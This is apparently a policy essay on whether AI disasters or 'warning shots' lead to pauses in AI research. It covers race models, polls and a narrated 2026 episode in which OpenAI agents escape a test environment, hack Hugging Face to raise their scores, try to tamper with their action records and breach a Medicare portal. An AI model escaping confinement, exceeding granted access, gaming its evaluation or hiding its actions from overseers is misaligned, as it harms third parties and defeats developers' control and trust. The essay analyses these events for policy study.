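Optimists about warning shots expect AI to fail at scale in ways that look like malice. For example, an AI employee might embezzle money, or an AI assistant might threaten its user, and then try to cover it up. These optimists think some AI systems would act too soon and get caught, for several reasons. AI ability is uneven, so a system could be brilliant at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether it would get away with it. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model with aims of its own might prefer a 1% chance of success now to no chance after it is replaced. A system might even cause a blackout that shuts it down, because it doesn't understand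 that it runs in a particular data centre.

Pessimists answer that there is only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and one too capable to fail, and that a system within that range would realise it should wait until it was more capable. Their argument requires AI systems to be patient and good judges of their own strength, and so far some are not. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, for example, failed to hide it. But developers will train later models not to do such things, and that training might remove the clumsy misbehaviour first and leave only the kind nobody notices.

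*Will there be warning shots?* makes a stronger argument, which would hold even if there were many visible failures. An AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People would learn from it about the dangers of weak systems. Yudkowsky and Soares add that danger doesn't grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

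They compare AI developers unfavourably with NASA. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the ground. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers can't trace the cause in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

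That is a good reason to doubt that accidents will teach people how to build safe AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will lead to a halt, since people can stop something without understanding it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this with an example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

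### Recognising a warning

Those politicians would have to explain the event to a public that might not see it as a warning. Suppose software that sets drug doses starts killing patients in several hospital chains. One hospital blames a nurse, another blames a faulty update, and a third, on its lawyers' advice, says nothing. By the time investigators find the common cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development therefore argue that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already know what such an event would mean and what they would want done about it.

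The film that made the Three Mile Island accident more alarming is some evidence for this. In AI, the signs people once expected to be alarming have mostly caused arguments. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, people around 2010 said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the public was largely indifferent. The behaviour was rare, the tests were artificial, and sceptics could say the model was only playing a role.

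However, preparing people also makes the event less surprising. Someone who has heard many predictions of an AI disaster may pay little attention to a real one. Campaigners probably do better to explain in general terms why AI is hard to control than to predict particular disasters.

Governments also need a practical way to order a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call this an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI work everywhere on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and think AI development will probably end in catastrophe if it continues as it is. Much of the Off Switch would rely on governments tracking who has the specialised chips that train large models and checking how they are used.

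Barnett and Scher think even a government that doubts the danger should want the ability to halt AI development, just as it might want an emergency plan for a flood it doesn't expect. Their argument is sensible, but much of the work remains. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, including which computers governments would have to monitor after a halt began. If a disaster struck before anyone had answered such questions, officials would probably use the powers they already had, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models.

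### Why a disaster might not slow a race

Even a government that understood the warning might keep going for fear of a rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this fear as a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. Each decides whether to deploy first (lead) or let the other do so (follow). The result depends on five quantities:

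- *V*, the value of the AGI if it is safe
- *p*, the chance that it is safe
- *D*, the cost to each country if it is not
- *I*, the leader's investment
- *S*, the share of the value that goes to the follower

The leader expects *p*(1 − *S*)*V* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects *pSV* − (1 − *p*)*D*. The disaster term, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both because an uncontrolled AGI would ruin both countries, whoever built it. It therefore cancels when a country compares leading with following, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice.

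Suppose the AGI is worth $2 trillion, the investment is $1 trillion and a disaster would cost each country $10 trillion. The AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. The leader expects to lose $1.4 trillion and the follower $2 trillion, so each country would rather lead. If the disaster would cost each country $100 trillion instead, the leader expects to lose $19.4 trillion and the follower $20 trillion. Leading is still better by $0.6 trillion.

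In this example, a country would rather lead than follow whenever the AGI is worth more than 1.25. It expects to gain from deploying the AGI only if the value is above 3.75, or above 26.25 if the disaster would cause a loss of 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster makes the region larger. Tan concludes that a warning shot that only convinced governments the danger was greater would not slow them down.

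The conclusion depends mostly on which options each country thinks it has. In the example, both would be better off if neither deployed, since neither would lose anything. Tan leaves that option out by assuming that the race has already begun and the rival will deploy regardless. Tan acknowledges that a nuclear standoff is different, because a country that holds back can expect peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant the country is to strike first. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, who look at the decision before a race starts and find that cooperation can be stable if the expected disaster is bad enough.

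The cancellation also requires both countries to have the same chance of building a safe system. If one believes its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%, the cost of a disaster gives it a reason to hurry. With a disaster cost of 10, that ten-point difference is worth 1, which covers the whole investment. The country would deploy an AGI of no value just to prevent the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. A warning shot could therefore speed up the race if each country thought its own AGI would be safer.

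The last important assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower got 40% of the value, neither country would hurry to deploy until the AGI was worth 6.25, the value at which deployment would also benefit the two countries combined. If they split the value equally, neither would gain by being first.

Tan's model may also understate the effect of a disaster. Tan treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be, but an AI that ran out of control would also suggest that AGI is less likely to be safe. That does affect the choice, because a country that loses control of its AGI doesn't get the prize. If the chance of safety fell from 80% to 40%, the threshold for leading would double, from 1.25 to 2.5. This increase would matter little if governments thought the prize was enormous.

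In Tan's view, a warning shot works only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could agree to share the benefits, or require developers to deposit money that they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice what the disaster would cost each country. Tan admits that nobody could deposit enough to cover global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage developers from rushing.

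### When a pause serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, using a model in which countries can reduce the danger. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each can race or pause. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it wins it has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state that wins is certain to keep control. A safe victory is worth 1, and if the winner loses control, both states lose an amount *C*.

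When the two states are level and the winner takes everything, their formulas give a state that races while its rival pauses an 82% chance of winning, instead of 50%. It will still prefer to pause if *C* is above about 1.6, meaning it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. But if its rival is racing, it will pause only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between those figures, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and each state does whatever it expects the other to do.

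The disaster now affects a state's choice because pausing can make it less likely. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether one country's restraint makes anyone safer. As with any national halt, that depends on how close its rival is in AI development.

Roussel and colleagues also find that a lead makes a joint pause harder in one respect. The leading state has less to gain from racing, but the trailing state has more, and the *C* it needs before it will join a pause can be as high as about 4.2. A warning shot would therefore have to frighten the trailing state most.

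The "pause" that Roussel and colleagues describe is more attractive than a real ban would be. They assume that a pausing state can still build superintelligence and be sure that it is safe, which nobody knows how to do. If a ban gave neither side anything, and a state that cheated was certain to win, each state would have a reason to cheat unless *C* was above about 5.7. A government that took human extinction seriously would put *C* far higher, but few governments have acted as if they take it seriously. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the government institutes set up from 2023 to test AI as evidence that attitudes are changing, but the governments with those institutes went on supporting AI development.

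In the model, a disaster could help in the range where both a race and a pause are stable, because there the two sides need a reason to expect each other to stop. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident could provide one by creating a Schelling point, an obvious choice that people can settle on without much negotiation. It might draw everyone's attention to the particular ability that caused the harm and make a ban on that ability the natural response. Both governments would have to see the same accident and believe the same account of it, so a secret failure inside one country's laboratory would not help, however frightening it was. Each government would also need some way to check that the other had stopped.

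### Is it a mistake to prevent small accidents?

If only an accident can bring about a ban, then preventing accidents makes a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety device stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. In 2040 a far more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. The benefit of preventing an accident may well outweigh the lower chance of a ban, so they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They propose that people concerned about AI should put more effort into "accident leveraging", which means using accidents that do occur to push for a ban, and should blame the whole industry instead of a few bad companies.

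On some assumptions, an AI accident would save more lives than it took, but those assumptions are guesses. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people but raise the chance of a lasting ban on AI development by one percentage point, and that such a ban would lower the risk of human extinction by ten points. On average, the accident would then save about eight million of the people now alive. But an accident might instead make a ban less likely, by leading to a quick repair that reassured everyone or by persuading a government to put the military in charge of AI. The same calculation would also justify causing the accident deliberately, which is a good reason to distrust it.

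Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object on moral grounds. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might prove unnecessary. They also think the plan would probably fail, because companies would call a small accident a glitch, a very large one might come too late, and a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

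In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their proposal doesn't support causing accidents. They also deny that it supports allowing them in any morally important sense, because nobody does everything possible to prevent every accident. This is a fair defence of preparing for accidents. But their original paper also says that people who take the idea seriously may have reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over licensing them in advance, because licensing is more likely to prevent accidents. Choosing a rule partly because it prevents fewer accidents comes very close to allowing them.

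Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about job losses. If AI replaced workers quickly enough, they argue, labour movements in many countries could demand a ban on frontier research, and companies would find mass unemployment harder to dismiss than a glitch. However, their plan might require AI's opponents to support faster automation at first, so that workers felt the harm. This seems open to much the same moral objection, although they argue that society generally accepts job losses from automation as legitimate.

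Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a workers' backlash against AI would succeed. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, fought new machinery in the nineteenth century and lost. Cappelen and colleagues' best modern example of a lasting ban on automation is New Jersey's rule that drivers may not pump their own petrol. Angry workers in the United States also have little influence over AI policy in China.

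Many campaigners for a pause object even to hoping for a disaster, because it would kill the people they are trying to protect. There is also a practical objection. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that it is hard to argue convincingly from an accident you did nothing to prevent. A campaigner who had already pressed for the missing safeguard would have a much better claim to be heard.

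## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

The AI incidents of 2026 quickly changed what American politicians and AI companies were willing to propose, but by early December they had not led to a halt in AI research or a new federal law. The most alarming incident was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is the best test so far of the idea that a frightening event will halt AI development, because the AI systems acted without instructions and nobody could blame a criminal. But it was a mild test, since the attack injured no one and did little economic damage.

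### From May to August

During a test of their hacking ability, the agents escaped the environment where OpenAI had confined them and broke into Hugging Face to get material that would help them score higher. The first signs appeared in May, but the public learned nothing until 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published an outside investigation on 26 August.

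Many observers called the attack a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, saw it as a wake-up call about security at the leading companies and about losing control of powerful AI. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The day before the disclosure, OpenAI had revealed that it shut down another internal model that had escaped its confines. In April, Anthropic had reported that a model gained access it was not supposed to have and emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park. The July attack probably surprised the public far more than it surprised the people who build these systems.

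### Why OpenAI did not have to tell anyone

No law required OpenAI to disclose the attack. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main American laws on frontier models, require large developers to report critical safety incidents. But as Booth explains, an incident counts only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, said that because the threshold is so high, companies would report only the most serious cases.

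FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by a think tank that studies technology law, notes that the state laws' definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but also cover a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents came close to that kind of deception when they tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Under SB 53, however, the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

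Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z. The enacted version takes effect in January 2027, so it could not have applied in July even if it had required disclosure.

A weak reporting law can prevent a backlash, because people can't be alarmed by an incident they never hear about. The Hugging Face attack became public partly because the victim was another company, which announced it before anyone knew the cause. A breach in Australia took longer to come out. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government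 did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government is now working on stricter rules for AI. This breach would not have met the American thresholds either, because its effects were so small.

### Bills within days, and a petition

OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing its testing and promising stronger protections around future training and tests. The pause was voluntary, so the company could decide when to end it.

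Congress began to react two days after the disclosure, on 23 July, when Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). According to Roll Call, a company without that ability could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a federal shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

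The sponsors had probably been working on the bill already, as Kingdon would predict, since few people could write one like it in two days. But the bill only provides for halting products, so it would do little to slow research. Moran presented it as compatible with progress, saying "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should."

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, appeared the same week with sponsors from both parties. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, one sponsor, Republican Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August another sponsor, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing to add language on how developers confine their models and for a committee to take up the bill in September.

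In a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. This was the demand that came closest to addressing AI self-improvement. The signatories included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides.

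Unlike the kill switch bill, the petition was about research, but it asked only for the means to slow research down, not for an immediate slowdown. The bill that responded to it, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would do less. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, track how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help. This would be useful, since nobody can enforce a limit on something they can't measure. But the bill's main provision would not stop a company whose measurements looked alarming.

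### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Over the following weeks Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, and senators opened inquiries. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI companies had to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as a harmless failure by one company, since less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

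Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Banking has a precedent, since some regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
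2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believed that even an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

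The essay is the clearest case of the incident changing what a leading developer said in public. But only its first step bound anyone, and that step let Anthropic continue training. The second step, which would limit progress, depends on rivals' cooperation. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Meta dissented, and a joint slowdown would achieve much less if a large developer stayed out. Other companies also had reason to be suspicious, since a joint slowdown tends to preserve the leader's advantage.

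Politicians took up the first step of Amodei's plan, inspection, much faster than the part that involved slowing down. In a newsletter published the day after the essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said the law should require them at every company. He later introduced one of the main federal bills.

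### A crowded September in Congress

By mid-September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. John Kennedy, a Republican, was about to introduce a kill switch bill in the Senate, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. But no bill had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

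Other senators were negotiating a broader bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The override was a serious obstacle. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders, citing the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" (letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation; ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. It pointed out that the companies' recent promises of transparency were voluntary.

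The House was no faster. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. A week later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers could agree on little.

Baumgartner and colleagues found a similar pattern in other areas of policy, where friction increases at each later stage of policymaking. The Hugging Face attack put AI on the agenda almost immediately, and lawmakers drafted bills within days. But they then had to settle older disputes that the attack had done nothing to resolve, such as who should regulate AI and whether federal law should override state laws.

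### Trump's changing position

President Trump at first rejected the alarm. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Less than three weeks later, the *Washington Examiner* reported, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Reuters, he said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

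These statements are less contradictory than they look, because Trump seems to accept some control over AI as long as it comes from his own officials' case-by-case decisions and not from laws or international rules. His administration had already acted this way in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

By December this had become something like a system of government approval, although Trump's June executive order had asked only for voluntary cooperation. A proposed law would require approval for each release, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as in effect formalising what the administration already does. Companies presumably cooperate because they have seen what can happen to one that doesn't. The task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety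 auditors.

The auditors could make a real difference, particularly if they can see models that a company uses only internally, but much depends on how independent they are. A company that chooses and pays its auditor has leverage over it, and Boeing's history with employees who approved their own company's aircraft is not encouraging. The arrangement is also as fragile as Project Impact was, because Congress has not written it into law.

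### Three bills that could block a model

In late November and early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much they would control and whether they would affect what companies do before release.

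| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block models | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous, plus emergency orders |
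| Internal deployment | The July text counts dangers from a model's development and use as well as its release | Approval applies to release | Testing before internal deployment as well as release |
| Limits on the pace of research | No | No | The regulator could impose them |

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three. Its July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for the biggest spenders, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the state laws because they use the same thresholds. The act also counts dangers from development, which improves on rules that apply only at release, but this matters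 less without binding standards.

MONITOR would work much like the 1938 drug law, since a company would need permission to release a model. While waiting, the company could keep using the model internally to develop the next one.

SAFE goes furthest and is the only one of the three that addresses self-improvement directly. It would let CAISI make companies set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them, and keep to those limits. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The law would not need to define self-improvement, because the regulator would decide what counted as enough oversight and could revise the rule as methods changed. The drawback is that the effect would depend on who ran the regulator. A cautious head might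 hardly ever approve faster progress, while one appointed by a president who opposed "robust regulation" might never use the power.

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders without being told to. Hugging Face, for instance, could have used such a rule against OpenAI.

SAFE is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, because Maloy is a Republican. Her co-sponsors published its outline on 19 November and were still asking for comments on the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justified it by saying the companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The FRONTIER Act had several Republican sponsors in July, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led it with Trahan, had not formally joined her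 revised version by early December.

SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the limits on the pace of research could not begin until the second half of 2028, more than two years after the Hugging Face attack.

### What was binding in early December

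The 2026 incidents had not led to a new federal statute for frontier developers. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills were still proposals. Three other laws predate the incidents. California's SB 53 was in force, but its high threshold had excused OpenAI from reporting. The RAISE Act was weeks from taking effect. The EU's AI Act has duties for makers of general-purpose models, though lawyers disagree about how far it covers internal deployment. The export controls on Anthropic's models had ended in June. The administration's review of new models and its deadline for auditors put pressure on companies, but neither was based on a law that Congress had passed for the purpose.

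Britain's response was also still a proposal. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. An agreement to report incidents would address the problem Australia had with OpenAI. An agreement that humans should stay in control would be harder to enforce, because companies can say they already comply.

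The companies, meanwhile, kept releasing models. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls at the end of June, the newest models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 18 November, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked it behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in the same ranking three weeks earlier, while only selected users could try it. OpenAI's agents had caused the scandal, yet within five months the company had replaced its best public model. The government's reviews may have delayed some of these releases, but the companies still released new models in quick succession.

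### How much did the attack achieve?

The political response was fast compared with the nine years between the *Lucky Dragon* and the test ban treaty. In June a bipartisan draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December Trahan and the sponsors of the other two leading bills had abandoned that idea and wanted the government to be able to block models. One of those bills would let officials limit the pace of research, which few in Congress had considered a year before.

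However, the attack was only part of the cause. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the shift in American debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking ability, three months before OpenAI's disclosure. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security and had tried to override state safety laws. The faster progress that worried Amodei would have kept worrying people without the attack. As with Three Mile Island, the incident seems to have strengthened a movement that was already under way.

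The number of bills also overstates progress towards a halt. Most of them would add procedures, such as testing, reporting, auditing and licensing, and developers could keep working while they complied. The Sanders bill is the main exception, and in September it was no closer to a vote than the others. Even Amodei, who was alarmed enough to ask for a slowdown, ruled out a halt.

The second reading describes the results better. Four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the backlash had produced detailed proposals and executive pressure but had not stopped the research. That is strong evidence that AI misbehaviour without deaths or visible damage does not quickly lead to a halt, but weak evidence about a disaster that kills people. It may be too early to judge even the Hugging Face attack, since Birkland normally waits two years before deciding what an event has changed. Democrats,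 who take control of Congress in January, were also promising action in early December, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

The attack's most important effect may be on the response to the next incident. In July the government had no AI law that let it stop a model after an escape, and Congress had to start by drafting one. If SAFE passed with its emergency powers, a Commerce Secretary could order a halt soon after a worse disaster, without waiting for Congress. Once the rest of the act took effect, CAISI could also restrict automated research. Neither would have to use these powers, and both would face pressure from the companies and from fear of China. But the slowest step, passing a law, would already be done, so the wording of these bills matters more than the number of politicians who say they are alarmed.

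## Does public hostility to AI lead to limits on AI research?

Public hostility to AI has limited where companies can build data centres and led to bans on a few uses of AI, but it has hardly restricted AI research. Most Americans, including most Republicans, think AI is developing too fast. Few of them rank AI anywhere near the cost of living when they vote, and those who act on their dislike mostly oppose data centres near their homes or apps with obvious victims.

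### What Americans think of the pace

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same of competing with China, the reason Trump gives for not slowing down.

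People who say AI is developing too fast may want it regulated rather than stopped. Poll questions are more informative when they mention a trade-off. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, polled 2,000 adults and found that 64% opposed building superhuman AI, either at all or until scientists could show that it was safe and controllable. But people lose nothing by supporting a ban on a technology that doesn't exist yet, and some would probably change their minds after developers had spent a few months advertising what people would lose under a ban.

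It is hard to tell whether the summer's incidents changed many minds. The most useful repeated question, reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 52% in June 2026. The only big jump came as ChatGPT spread, without a disaster, and unlike the alarm in Downs's cycle, the concern has not faded in three years. But the 2026 survey ended on 28 June, less than three weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. AP-NORC's September poll used a different question, so comparing it with Pew's would not show whether opinion had changed.

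Answers to another repeated survey question did change. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. An escaped hacking agent is unlikely to have caused that increase.

### Few people vote on it

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, AI had low salience, the pollsters' term for how important people consider an issue compared with others. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a July survey in which 2,779 registered voters named, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Economic issues came first with 29%. AI is not on the published list, which includes every answer that at least 4% of voters gave. In April, only 6% of senior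 congressional staff put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

Both surveys came before OpenAI's disclosure, but the ranking looked much the same afterwards. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities at the end of October. An AP-NORC survey also put living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

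Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to vote for on that issue. In July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest share among the twelve policy areas that Daniller and colleagues list. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. A party could win these people over by promising to restrict AI research, but it could also ignore them without losing many votes.

Few voters follow AI policy, which also makes political money more effective, because legislators can side with donors at little risk of losing votes. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised $125 million in 2025, mainly from the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put another $65 million into groups active in state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.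 Some of Leading the Future's early advertisements praised Republicans for their loyalty to Trump and did not mention AI, which suggests that its strategists doubted that defending AI would win votes.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters were much more decisive about data centres. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Americans had voted on 47 local measures about them by 4 November, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. Forty-one of those votes took place on midterm election day. Ohio had 21 of them, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Granville, banned data centres outright, and four others banned any that use more than 25 megawatts.

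Residents in these towns had already put the issue on the ballot, so the towns were probably more hostile than most. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans also favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Some of the fights have also led to recall elections, which *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) tracks along with the measures.

The best evidence that AI influenced a major race in the midterms is that Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won an Ohio seat in the US Senate after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". This evidence isn't very strong, because Trump's approval rating had been 34% in July and Brown had plenty of other issues to campaign on.

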